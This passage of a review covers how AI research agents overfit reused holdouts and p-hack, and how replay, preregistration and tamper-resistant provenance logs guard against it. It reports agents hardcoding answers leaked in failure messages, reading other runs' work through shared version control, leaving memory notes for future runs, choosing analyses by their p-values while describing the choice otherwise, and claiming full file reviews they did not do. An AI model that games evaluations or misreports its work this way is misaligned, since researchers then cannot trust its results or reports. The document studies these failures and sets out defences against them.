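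- Researchers often check only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best. Blum and Hardt point out that this amounts to running the Ladder by hand.
- Successful strategies are simple. Bertran and colleagues proposed this explanation for research agents in June 2026.

The last explanation is that a short description can specify only a limited number of strategies, and a large holdout can estimate the accuracy of all of them at once. Bertran and colleagues support this with their finding that a fresh agent given a 32-token prompt could largely match a result.

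They also limited the agent's feedback after each attempt to a single bit, which showed whether the new model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw the actual scores. With at most 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible histories before the seventh improvement. This number affects the margin of error only through its logarithm, so with 5,000 validation cases the margin grows from 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement to only 4.7 at the seventh. A sharper calculation for classification gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the observed gaps between validation and holdout accuracy were at most 1.9 points.

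The evidence for the 32-token prompts is less rigorous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 cases, the corresponding formula allows an error of up to about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose, so they rely mainly on the successful reproductions.

### Does simplicity protect against thousands of attempts?

Bertran and colleagues let their agents make up to several hundred attempts. If every successful strategy is simple, thousands more attempts need not matter in principle, because they would only revisit the same limited set of strategies. This seems plausible for large datasets and agents that see only scores.

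It is much less convincing for small scientific datasets. Scientific claims are usually simple too, whether they are true or false. In the hospital example, three yes-or-no choices turned 200 tests into 1,600 analyses. Identifying one of them takes only 11 bits, far fewer than a 32-token prompt contains. Suppose an agent tries all 1,600 on the same holdout, the analyses are independent, and none of the correlations they test for is real. The strongest correlation would still be about 0.18 if the holdout is equivalent to 402 independent records, which is larger than the real correlation of 0.10 that the hospitals hope to find. With 50,000 independent records, it would be about 0.016.

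Shin's forecasting agent shows the same problem. The winning method in Run 2 can be described in one sentence, but more than half of its advantage on the 65 search quarters disappeared on later ones. Changes in the economy may explain part of that drop. The one-bit feedback also doesn't solve the problem of a small holdout. With 402 records instead of 5,000, the margin at the seventh improvement would be about 17 percentage points.

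The history of benchmarks is therefore reassuring about reusing a holdout with tens of thousands of cases, but it doesn't justify testing thousands of times on a holdout of a few hundred patients.

### When the error message contains the answer

So far the agent has learned about the data only through scores, but a careless evaluator can reveal much more. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to write a program that identifies which verses of the Quran someone is reciting and divides the transcript into verses. The data came from 258 recordings, which speech-recognition software had transcribed with errors. Each agent worked on the task three times, for up to 30 attempts or one hour. The score adds up three kinds of error, so lower is better, and an empty program scores 2.0.

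Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. But whenever a program failed on a recording, the evaluator's report included the correct verse numbers. The final Codex programs each contained 19 to 41 hardcoded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One Codex program mapped a particular garbled transcript directly to its answer. Codex was only modestly ahead after 13 attempts, about where Claude Code stopped. It gained most of its lead afterwards, largely by adding special cases for the remaining failures.

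This first study had no holdout, so a higher score could have come from a better method or a memorised answer. For a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues withheld 107 recordings, removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told the agents about the holdout and isolated the runs from one another. The hardcoding disappeared, but because they made all four changes together, it is unknown how much each contributed.

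The agents still overfitted, but less severely. Two Codex runs had an error of about 0.008 on the search data and about 0.08 on the holdout. Even so, Codex's programs identified and divided verses better than Claude Code's on the withheld recordings, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. Memorising answers had made the first comparison meaningless, but it did not mean Codex's underlying method was bad.

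Askarbekuly and colleagues conclude that a failure report may show the input and the agent's prediction, but never the correct answer. If the agent will be tested on the same hidden holdout again, showing even the inputs reveals too much, so the custodian should return only the agreed verdict.

### One pass rate from 19 cases

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that follows this advice. Its agents rewrite the instructions that another language model uses to review contracts. The largest test used 81 cases as search data and 19 as a holdout. The agents that propose changes never see the held-out cases. After each round, the coordinating program takes only the overall pass rate from the holdout and uses it to watch for overfitting.

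The pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the search data and by 10.5 points on the holdout. Wahi considers such similar gains unlikely to be a coincidence. The holdout gain is encouraging but weak evidence, because it amounts to only two of 19 cases. If only two cases changed, and each was equally likely to improve or worsen, both would improve a quarter of the time. Wahi also reports that rerunning an unchanged test often moved the result by up to one case.

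Wahi is more cautious about the other holdouts, which had four to eight cases, and compares them to a smoke alarm because they can show that something has gone badly wrong but can't measure an improvement.

Repeated tests can also reveal the answers in a small holdout, even if each test returns only one number. If an agent could submit its own answers to 19 yes-or-no cases, it could change one answer at a time, see whether the pass rate rose or fell, and learn every correct answer in 20 submissions. Wahi's system avoids this because its agents submit instructions and don't receive the held-out score. But a researcher who stops the search when the held-out pass rate peaks has used the holdout to choose the result, and needs other data to confirm it.

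### Many agents sharing one holdout

All tests on a holdout share one test budget, whoever runs them. Suppose ten agents each test 20 false claims on the same ten hospitals, and each corrects for its own 20 tests. Each agent has at most a 2.5% chance of a false pass in the claimed direction. Across all 200 tests, the chance of at least one false pass is about 22% if the tests are independent. If the researcher reports only the agent that passed, readers will see a result corrected for 20 tests and won't know about the other 180.

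The Ladder has the same weakness. Zheng showed that if an entrant has M accounts, the holdout must be about M times as large to keep the same accuracy guarantee. An entrant who opens a new account for every submission gets every score, just as they would without the Ladder. Even a leaderboard that shows only exact ranks can reveal every holdout answer. An entrant with two accounts can change one answer at a time and watch which account moves ahead, until every answer is right.

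Separate sessions of an agent are like separate accounts, and they can share information without anyone planning it. In the recitation project, one Codex run used a shared version-control database to read earlier logs and another agent's unfinished solution. Claude Code twice saved notes for "future runs" in its long-term memory. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the contaminated runs from their second study and gave each new run its own copy of the files, without shared history or test data.

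The custodian should therefore keep a single count of the tests run on each holdout, across all agents, sessions and research teams. It also helps to collect all frozen claims before testing any of them, and to release the verdicts together. No claim can then depend on another's result, so dividing the error allowance by the total number of claims is enough, even if several pass.

But with 200 claims, a true correlation of 0.10 would pass only about 5% of the time. If the agents first compare their findings on the search data and submit only the best three, the same correlation would pass about 35% of the time.

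## Checking a result when no data can be withheld

Some datasets are too small to split. In the example of six clinics with 50 patients each, a test on two withheld clinics would miss a real correlation of 0.10 about nine times out of ten. In other projects, someone gives the agent the complete file before anybody thinks of a holdout. When the agent then reports a significant result, the only data available to test it are the data the agent searched.

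The agent itself can still be tested by rerunning it. It can start afresh from the same instructions any number of times, on slightly different data, whereas a human analyst would remember the earlier work. In November 2026, Gunsilius and colleagues published a method that uses such reruns to estimate how strongly the agent's choice of analysis depended on the p-value, and then corrects the p-value.

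### The replay method

Suppose an agent has searched all the hospital records and reports that low sodium predicts readmission, with a p-value of u = 0.02. The researcher then does the following:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the data, each much smaller than the whole.
2. Run the agent's final code, unchanged, on every subsample. This gives a new p-value for the same analysis each time.
3. Call a subsample *favourable* if its p-value is at most u, and *unfavourable* otherwise.
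4. Start a fresh agent on some subsamples of each kind, with the original instructions and no knowledge of the first result. Each agent searches its subsample and chooses an analysis.
5. Ask each agent to state its statistical model and its null hypothesis (the claim of no effect that the p-value tests). Only then show it the original agent's statement and ask whether the two match.
6. Compute a1, the share of agents on favourable subsamples that chose the original analysis, and a0, the same share on unfavourable subsamples.

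The corrected p-value is

p_sel = u·a1 / (u·a1 + (1 − u)·a0)

If sodium has nothing to do with readmission, the sodium test gives p ≤ 0.02 in 200 of 10,000 datasets. With a1 = 0.6, the agent reports sodium in 60% of those 200, or 120. With a0 = 0.3, it reports sodium in 30% of the other 9,800, or 2,940. The agent therefore reports sodium 3,060 times in all, and the p-value is 0.02 or less in 120 of those reports, so the corrected p-value is 120/3,060, or 0.039.

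The correction depends on the ratio of a1 to a0. If the two are equal, the agent's choice did not depend on the p-value, which stays at 0.02. If the agent never chooses the analysis on unfavourable subsamples, the corrected p-value is 1. Gunsilius and colleagues call p_sel/u the *selection multiplier*, which is about 2 in this example.

Because a1 and a0 are estimates, the method also computes an upper 95% limit for p_sel and counts the finding as significant only if that limit is below 0.05. In the sodium example, the limit would be roughly 0.052 with 100 reruns of each kind, so the finding would not be significant, but it would be if 250 reruns of each kind lowered the limit to roughly 0.047.

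The subsamples have to look like real datasets. The usual bootstrap draws records with replacement, so an agent may notice duplicate records and change its analysis. In early trials, agents spent time trying to make sense of a codebook that still gave the original number of participants, so the researchers adjusted those numbers.

### False findings before and after correction

Gunsilius and colleagues first replaced the agent with a simple program. Given six outcomes with no effects, it reported the one with the smallest p-value 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, which produced a false finding about 22% of the time. With 100 reruns of each kind, the correction reduced that rate to 4.2%.

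The researchers then simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any of nine outcomes, and asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of its usable reports, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. The researchers ran the full replay on GPT-6-Luna, which had the highest rate, and also tested it on data from three published economics studies after shuffling the treatment or inventing one.

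| Data without real effects | Significant by the agent's own p-value | Significant after replay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 simulated trials | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| 102 datasets from three real studies | 97.1% | 5.9% |

With about 100 datasets in each row, the corrected rates could be off by several percentage points, but the improvement is much larger than that. Some of it arises because the method has no estimate when no rerun chooses the original analysis, and it then treats the finding as not significant. In the simulated trials, agents chose the original analysis again on only 10% of favourable subsamples and 0.3% of unfavourable ones. For 19 of the 99 findings, none of the finding's 640 reruns chose it.

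### Minimum wages and immigration

A well-known 1994 study by Card and Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05, with neighbouring Pennsylvania as the comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents these data and asked for the most statistically compelling finding among the analyses they could defend. GPT-6-Luna reported that the increase had *raised* employment by about three full-time-equivalent workers per restaurant. The researchers then reran it on 3,000 subsamples of 150 restaurants, and did the same with other models:

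| Agent | Reported p-value | Chosen again, favourable | Chosen again, unfavourable | Corrected p-value (upper limit) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 12.6% | 7.2% | 0.043 (0.052) |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 23.4% | 12.7% | 0.051 (0.058) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 18.1% | 8.9% | 0.053 (0.062) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 90.2% | 90.4% | 0.041 (0.042) |

The results from the three GPT models all narrowly lose significance once the upper limit is taken into account. Their analyses had no obvious flaws, and another model that reviewed GPT-6-Luna's reruns found 98.5% of them methodologically sound. But the agents were at least twice as likely to choose a given measure of employment when it produced the smallest p-value, and reviewing one finished analysis cannot reveal this pattern.

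Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, did not lead with the most compelling result in 97% of its reruns, and it used nearly the same analysis whatever the data showed. It still reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials.

A second application used surveys of 154,921 people in 46 countries. The request came from a fictional group that favours immigration and wanted evidence on whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. GPT-6-Luna tried six outcomes, all with negative estimates, and chose support for the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate" (p = 0.012). In its log, it described the comparison as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". Yet it chose that analysis again on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and only 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. The corrected p-value is 0.030, with an upper limit below 0.05, so the finding is still significant at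 the 5% level.

### Why agents' own corrections are not enough

Agents often notice that they have run many tests and correct for this without being asked. In the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and applied Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. This raised the smallest p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas the replay gave 0.053.

Such a correction is valid only if the list of analyses is fixed in advance and includes everything the agent might have reported. GPT-6.1-Sol's list contained only the analyses it happened to run. On the subsamples, the number of analyses it counted ranged from 6 to 194, and at least a quarter of the reruns chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. Together, the reruns produced 129 different analyses. The original list was therefore too short for a valid correction, although correcting for it was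 enough to eliminate the finding. Correcting for 38 analyses would raise the p-value from 0.027 to 1.

In the simulated trials with no real effect, GPT-6-Luna corrected 58% of its significant findings, and the other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs. But no agent returned the corrected p-value as its main one, and only 7% to 25% of the reports gave the corrected value in their opening lines. Depending on the agent, 31% to 85% of openings gave no concrete reason to doubt the result, so a reader may have to look further down for the agent's own warning.

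These corrections can also discard real effects. GPT-6.1-Sol reported the same analysis in 49 simulated trials with a moderate true effect. It corrected for 18 tests in 40 of these trials and made no correction in the other nine. It judged 30 of the 49 effects significant. Gunsilius and colleagues instead ranked each p-value among those from 51 trials without effects in which the agent had reported the same analysis, and 39 of the 49 effects remained significant.

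### Four assumptions

The units in the subsamples must be independent of each other. For a claim about hospitals in general, the researcher has to draw whole hospitals, as Gunsilius and colleagues drew whole countries in the immigration study. Small projects therefore have few possible subsamples. With six clinics, for example, there are only 15 ways to choose two. The method does not cover time series, so it could not have helped with Shin's growth forecasts.

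The method estimates the correction on small subsamples and applies it to the full data. This assumes stable selection, and can fail if the agent chooses differently when it has more data. Suppose urea has a real link to readmission that is 3 standard errors from zero in the full records, and the agent usually selects it. In a subsample a tenth of the size, the link is only about 0.95 standard errors from zero, so the agent will often choose something else. More reruns would only estimate the wrong correction more precisely.

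The immigration study's subsamples, by contrast, were too large a fraction of the data. They contained 16 of the 46 countries, about a third, while the proof requires a vanishing fraction. Standard errors based on 16 countries are also rather unreliable.

The matching step compares the agents' reports of what they did, and assumes that these reports accurately describe what their code does. If the code has a bug, the same bug runs on every subsample. For weaker agents, Gunsilius and colleagues recommend that a stronger model check the matches, as GPT-6.1-Sol did for GPT-6-Luna in the minimum-wage study.

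The method assumes that the researcher wrote the prompt without looking at results, which is probably the easiest assumption to break. If a researcher reads a first report and adds "look more closely at sodium", nearly every rerun will choose sodium, on both favourable and unfavourable subsamples. Then a1 and a0 are both close to 1, and the method makes no correction. The same happens if the researcher explored the data before writing the first prompt. Replay therefore can't correct for the researcher's own search of the data, though it can still help when the agent has seen all of it.

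Model memory can cause the same problem. An agent that remembers a published finding may repeat the analysis behind it whatever the subsample shows, even if the original authors picked that analysis for its p-value. Claude Sonnet 5.5 named Card and Krueger in 18.7% of its sessions. Its multiplier was 1.00 with the original data and 1.01 when the researchers disguised the data, so recognition doesn't seem to explain its behaviour in that study. For the three other economics studies, the researchers disguised the data from the start and found no mention of the authors or titles in 24,542 session logs.

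### Replay compared with a holdout

A holdout test runs the frozen code once, whereas replay takes hundreds or thousands of agent sessions for a single finding. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the code took to run. Using a small pilot to decide how to divide the reruns between the two kinds of subsample cut the number required by a factor of three to five.

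In return, the agent can search all the data and the researcher can decide to run the check afterwards. Withholding data costs power, but replay does too. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials in which the programme really did raise employment. The last column below is a calculation for a trial in which a custodian withholds a random half of the participants:

| True rise in employment | Test planned in advance, all data | Replay, when the agent reported a real effect | Test on the withheld half |
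| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.2 percentage points | 79% | 56% | about 50% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99% | 89% | about 86% |

The last column also applies only if the agent has picked employment, which is harder when it sees only half of the participants. Replay therefore has modestly more statistical power here.

However, replay corrects only the p-value of one finding. It leaves the estimated effect as inflated as before and can't show whether the finding holds in other hospitals or later years. A holdout can correct the inflation and test the finding in those settings, and it works regardless of the agent's habits or what the researcher told it. A holdout is the better choice where it would have reasonable power, and replay is mainly useful when a holdout is no longer possible.

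### Preregistering the whole analysis

The first column of that table shows a third option, in which the researcher writes the complete analysis into the first prompt before anyone has looked at the data. Nobody can then choose the analysis based on the results, so the test can use every record at full statistical power. However, the agent can only carry out the plan, so it can't discover that a different measurement matters more.

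Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, and most of it also applies to agents that analyse data. The plan gives the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the limits on retries, the exclusion rules, the main outcome and the statistical test. A researcher who wants to check robustness with three models has to name them all in the plan and report the results from each. The plan may include choices that depend on the data if it states the rule beforehand, such as "if more than 20% of sodium values are missing, use chloride instead".

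To show how much these details matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency to be pulled towards a number mentioned earlier. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong shift away from the number.

The plan must also specify how the results lead to a conclusion. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the question and survey programme from the immigration example, and each agent wrote a research design before its analysis. Claude Code's designs implied about 20 statistical models per run, but the agent ran 2.6 times as many. With a neutral prompt, it concluded in 2 of 20 runs that immigration reduces support for social policy. When the prompt asked it to select the results that best fit this hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18 of 20 runs.

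The estimates barely changed. The share that were negative and significant rose from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. The main change was in the rule for reaching a verdict. Twelve of the 20 designs written under the second prompt had no explicit rule, and at least ten of those runs found support. Only three runs loosened a rule. The other agent, Codex, went from three supportive verdicts to five. Alizadeh and colleagues would have missed the effect if they had compared only the coefficients, and a plan that lists the regressions but has no decision rule would not reveal it either.

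Runs that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds make an undisclosed search easy, which answers the objection, cited by Vaccaro, that there is little to gain from registering them. A more serious objection is that a researcher can search first and register the winning run afterwards. The template asks for the history of pilot tests and a statement that data collection has not begun, but a dishonest researcher can lie about both. With an existing dataset, readers need evidence that nobody had opened it before registration.

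### Testing on a model that does not exist yet

Sometimes a language model produces the measurements being analysed. Suppose the hospitals use one to read 6,000 discharge notes and mark which patients were confused, and then test whether confusion predicts readmission. The researcher can reword the prompt until the link becomes statistically significant. Ordinary preregistration offers little protection, because anyone can try the model on the notes before registering the analysis.

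*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes checking a result with a model that has not been released yet. The researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers it with a rule for which future models qualify. The researcher then runs the procedure on the first qualifying model released after registration and reports that result. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. It might specify the model families, a maximum price, a minimum benchmark score and the share of unreadable answers at which the researcher moves on to the next release.

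The paper tested the idea on two tasks with known answers, using 20 models and 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings). In one task, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. Presumably none were. In the other, they read food diaries for 100 pairs of consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories, which should be the later day about half the time. A configuration counted as a successful manipulation if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to pick the later day at least 53% of the time.

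| Task | Successful manipulations | Failed on the next model | Worked again on the next model | Success rate over all usable results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) | 6 (26%) | 12% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) | 12 (27%) | 24% |

The last column, calculated from the paper's full results, shows how often configurations succeeded overall. In the diary task, configurations that had worked on the current model succeeded on the next one only slightly more often than arbitrary configurations (27% versus 24%), as should happen with a good unseen test. In the review task they succeeded about twice as often as arbitrary ones, so some of the manipulation carried over.

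A false-positive rate of a quarter is unsurprising because the threshold was very low. A model guessing at random would have about a 31% chance of picking the later day at least 53 times out of 100. An ordinary one-sided 5% test requires at least 59. Only two of the 184 usable diary results reached 59%, and neither configuration did so again on the next model.

The researchers also followed their own protocol, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven configurations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. In the diary task, real effects were about as likely to replicate on the next model as on the same model. The median wait for the next model is about 10 days. Waiting without registering would not help, because four of the six models released later could still be manipulated by at least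 one of the 11 configurations.

The new model measures the same patients again. If confused patients in these 6,000 records returned more often by chance, a newer model that reads the notes correctly will find the same pattern. To rule out chance, the hospitals would still need new patients or a plan written before anyone looked at the readmissions.

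## Keeping a record of where data and results came from

A holdout test, like a plan written in advance, needs evidence of who opened the data and when. Few systems provide it. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run.

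### A graph of files and steps

A lineage record can be drawn as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The usual vocabulary comes from W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium. It has three main types of point:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed content, such as a data file, a script or a report.
- An *activity* happens over time and uses or produces entities. Running a script is an activity.
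- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity. It can be a person, an organisation or a program, so the hospitals' data office and the analysis agent are both agents in this sense.

The arrows have fixed names and lead from a result back towards its origin:

| Relation | Example |
| --- | --- |
| used | The test run *used* the holdout file |
| wasGeneratedBy | The results table *wasGeneratedBy* the test run |
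| wasDerivedFrom | The filtered file *wasDerivedFrom* the holdout file |
| wasAssociatedWith | The test run *wasAssociatedWith* the data office |

If someone corrects a sodium value, the corrected file is a new entity. Otherwise the record would link old results to data that did not exist when the script ran.

An activity can use an entity without deriving anything from it, as in W3C's example of a painter who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas. For a holdout, the *used* arrows matter most, because once the agent has read the withheld readmissions, nobody can show that they didn't influence its choices. The holdout stayed hidden if the graph is complete and no path leads from the frozen script back to the holdout.

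### What PROV-AGENT adds

In an ordinary workflow, a person decides the order of the scripts in advance, but in an agent's session, a model's output determines which script runs next. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, points out that a record of the order alone cannot explain why one script ran instead of another. The record also needs to include the model version, the model's input, the decision rule and the branch that followed.

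*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C vocabulary to cover this. It records each tool call, such as running a script, as an activity linked to the model calls that informed it. Each model call is linked to its prompt, its response, and the model's name, provider and settings. The agent's resulting decision is an entity that later steps can use.

Souza and colleagues designed it around metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics model scores several ways to print the next one, and a language model picks one. A bad choice can affect every later layer. A researcher can trace it back to the prompt, scores and sensor data behind it, or forward to the layers it affected. The live link to the printer's sensors was still under development, so the team demonstrated this tracing on a workflow that imitates the real one.

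In the hospital example, tracing back from the choice of sodium might lead to a prompt containing 200 p-values, which would show that the agent had seen the results before it chose. Tracing forward from a prompt that accidentally contained a holdout score would identify every later analysis that the score could have influenced. The graph shows what information the model had, but not which part of it determined the choice.

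### The minimum record for a holdout test

What to record depends on the claim that the record has to support. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging but does not say which records would settle a given claim. For the claim that an analysis passed a test on unseen data, the minimum is:

| Item | Why the test needs it |
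| --- | --- |
| Hashes of the data files | They show that the agent searched the right file and that nobody changed the holdout after the split |
| Split rule and random seed | Someone with access to the data can repeat the split |
| Every attempt, including failures | The count shows how widely the agent searched, and each holdout test uses up part of the error allowance |
| Versions of the code and software | The same script can give other numbers, or crash, under different versions |
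| Model version, settings and prompts | Another version may choose differently, and may remember different published data |
| Web and file access | The agent may find a copy of the holdout outside its folder |
| Time of the freeze | It must be earlier than the test |
| Every access to the holdout | One early look by a person or program can invalidate the test |

Even if the seed is recorded, somebody could have tried 50 seeds and kept the most convenient split. The hospitals can prevent this by agreeing to use the numbers from a future lottery draw as the seed. This seed can be public, unlike a data simulator's, because it reveals which hospitals are withheld but not what their records contain.

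Software versions matter for reproducing results. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 10,388 published biomedical notebooks (files that combine code and results) whose listed software could still be installed. Only 1,203 ran without an error, and 879 reproduced the original result.

*Discover, Falsify, Revise* (2026), which describes agents that design models of cells, is a good example of detailed logging of language model calls. For every call, the system logs the search history, hashes of the request and response, the returned code and the name of the model that answered. It leaves some settings at the provider's defaults, so the request alone does not show their values.

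A record should also distinguish unknown values from zero. The ledger in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) lists only sessions that ran, so the paper gives the number of failed and aborted calls as "not obtainable" instead of zero. Corrections should leave the old entry in place. The project behind *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) has a ledger of 310 numbered claims. It has marked 24 of them as superseded, each with a pointer to its replacement.

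### Publishing a hash before the test

With SHA-256, a common hash function, the same file always gives the same 64-character code, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different one. This allows a researcher to commit to an analysis without revealing it:

1. The researcher puts the script, the claim and the pass criterion into one archive, together with a long random string.
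2. The researcher computes the archive's hash and posts it somewhere that records the time of arrival.
3. The custodian runs the test.
4. The researcher releases the archive, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

If the hashes match, the archive existed in exactly this form when the researcher posted the hash. The random string prevents anyone from guessing the claim from the hash. Without it, a file that names one of 200 measurements and one of two directions has only 400 possible versions, and anyone could hash all 400 to find the one that matches.

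Timestamps have to come from a third party, because researchers can set the dates in their own version-control files to whatever they like. *Inside the Trap* (2026), a study of servers that run language-model agents, therefore dates its predictions by when they reached GitHub, a public code-hosting site. It discloses that some arrived after the experiments had been submitted, but before any results existed.

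A matching hash does not prove that the researcher had never seen the holdout. *Inside the Trap* reports that a scan of every line the predicting agents added found no use of withheld data, but acknowledges that someone could still have read the data. For one prediction, the data were already in the repository, and the only safeguard was an instruction telling the agent not to look at them.

A hash commitment also doesn't prove that it was the only one made. A researcher who has access to the holdout could post hashes of 40 false claims, test them all and reveal only one that passed. The custodian should therefore hold the data and publish how many commitments it received.

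The script that runs must also be the one in the archive, so the custodian has to hash it again just before the test. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure, in which someone edits a claim after its approval. Every document is authentic, but the evidence, the analysis and the approval still refer to the old version.

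A custodian, such as the data office, can also make a commitment by publishing a hash of the holdout before the search. It then cannot swap in easier data unnoticed. Ning and colleagues used commitments to keep some measured values private, and revealed the final scores only after the agents had finished proposing candidates.

### Tracing one number to the raw file

Suppose the hospital report says: "In ten withheld hospitals, low sodium was linked to readmission (correlation 0.11, p = 0.03)." A shortened lineage record might look like this, with only the first four characters of each hash:

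| Step | Run by | Used | Produced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split by hospital, seed 48213 | Data office, 2 March | raw.csv (a41f) | search.csv (07be), holdout.csv (c92d) |
| Attempt 212 of 240 | Analysis agent, 4 March | search.csv (07be) | sodium.py (5d30), search_results.csv (b8e2) |
| Freeze | Researcher, 5 March | sodium.py (5d30), claim.txt (e8a6) | freeze.zip (91cc) |
| Exclude patients | Data office, 6 March, 14:02 | holdout.csv (c92d), sodium.py (5d30) | filtered.csv (3b7a) |
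| Compute correlation | Data office, 6 March, 14:03 | filtered.csv (3b7a), sodium.py (5d30) | results.csv (f204) |
| Write report | Analysis agent, 7 March | results.csv (f204), search_results.csv (b8e2) | report.md (6e1b) |

A reader who wants to check the 0.11 works backwards:

1. The sentence in report.md points to a cell in the table results.csv.
2. That table came from running sodium.py on filtered.csv. The script's hash, 5d30, is the same as at the freeze.
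3. The filtered file has 1,912 rows. The script made it from the 2,000 rows of holdout.csv by dropping 27 patients under 18 and 61 who died in hospital, as the frozen analysis required.
4. The 2,000 rows are the ten hospitals that the split rule and the seed selected from raw.csv.

A list of files isn't detailed enough for the first of these links. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents, includes a ledger that maps each number in the paper to a line in a frozen file.

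This detail matters because agents often report real numbers from the wrong place. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 256 numerical claims in 18 papers written by agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The equivalent mistake in the hospital report would be to give 0.13, the correlation in the search hospitals, as the holdout result. Searching the files for "0.13" would miss the error, because that number is in search_results.csv. In the study, this kind of search missed 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers.

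Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the files. People judged 78 of the 85 numbers it certified to be traceable. But it certified only 23% of the numbers it evaluated, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a missing link is a reason to ask where the number came from, not evidence of fraud. If the link is recorded during the work, nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards.

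### Logs that the agent writes

The simplest way to get a record is to ask the agent to keep one. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) gave an agent a registry for its hypotheses, the evidence for each and the probability it assigned to them. The registry keeps every change. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or less. One hypothesis started at 0.35 and was marked as refuted at 0.16.

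A registry like this could show why the agent gave up on urea, which a list of opened files can't. But the agent supplies the entries and the probabilities, and nothing stops it from leaving out an analysis.

Agents often give a misleading account of their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and compared the final reports with logs of what the agents had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) found that some agents' final reports did not match independent file-system logs.

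Even an honest summary leaves out a lot. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that agents' final messages referred to about one action in eleven across 5,851 real programming sessions. Leaving out most commands keeps a summary readable, but it also means the summary can't be used to count how many analyses the agent tried.

### Logs that the computing environment captures

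K-Dense BYOK, a research assistant that runs on the user's own computer, keeps two records. The agent writes its hypotheses and reasons in a notebook, and the application separately logs every action the agent takes. Each log entry lists the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files that the action read or wrote in the working folder, with their hashes.

The application labels each link between a step and a file according to the evidence for it. A link is *observed* if the tool named the file or if comparing the folder before and after a command shows the change. It is *inferred* if a neighbouring step could have made the change, and *declared* if the model's statement is the only evidence. The application also flags earlier citations of a figure that the agent has since redrawn. This record is much stronger evidence than the agent's own account, but Brueckner and colleagues work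 for the company that makes the software. They also acknowledge several gaps, including that the log does not yet capture software versions or random seeds.

The most serious gap for a holdout is that comparing a folder before and after a command reveals only the files that changed, so it misses a script that reads holdout.csv and prints one number. Tools that trace every file a program opens would catch this. Keeping the holdout on the custodian's own computer, where a separate log records each request, is safer still.

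The log also needs protection from the agent. K-Dense BYOK gives its agent no tool for writing to the log, but the log is a plain text file in the project folder. The agent can run commands with the user's permissions, so the operating system would probably let it edit the log.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) ranks logs by how well they resist such changes: unprotected, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and digitally signed. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before, so if someone changes entry 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. Someone who controls the whole log can hide the change by recomputing the hashes from that point on, unless an outsider already has a copy of one of them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) therefore proposes registering the latest hash with an outside service at regular intervals.

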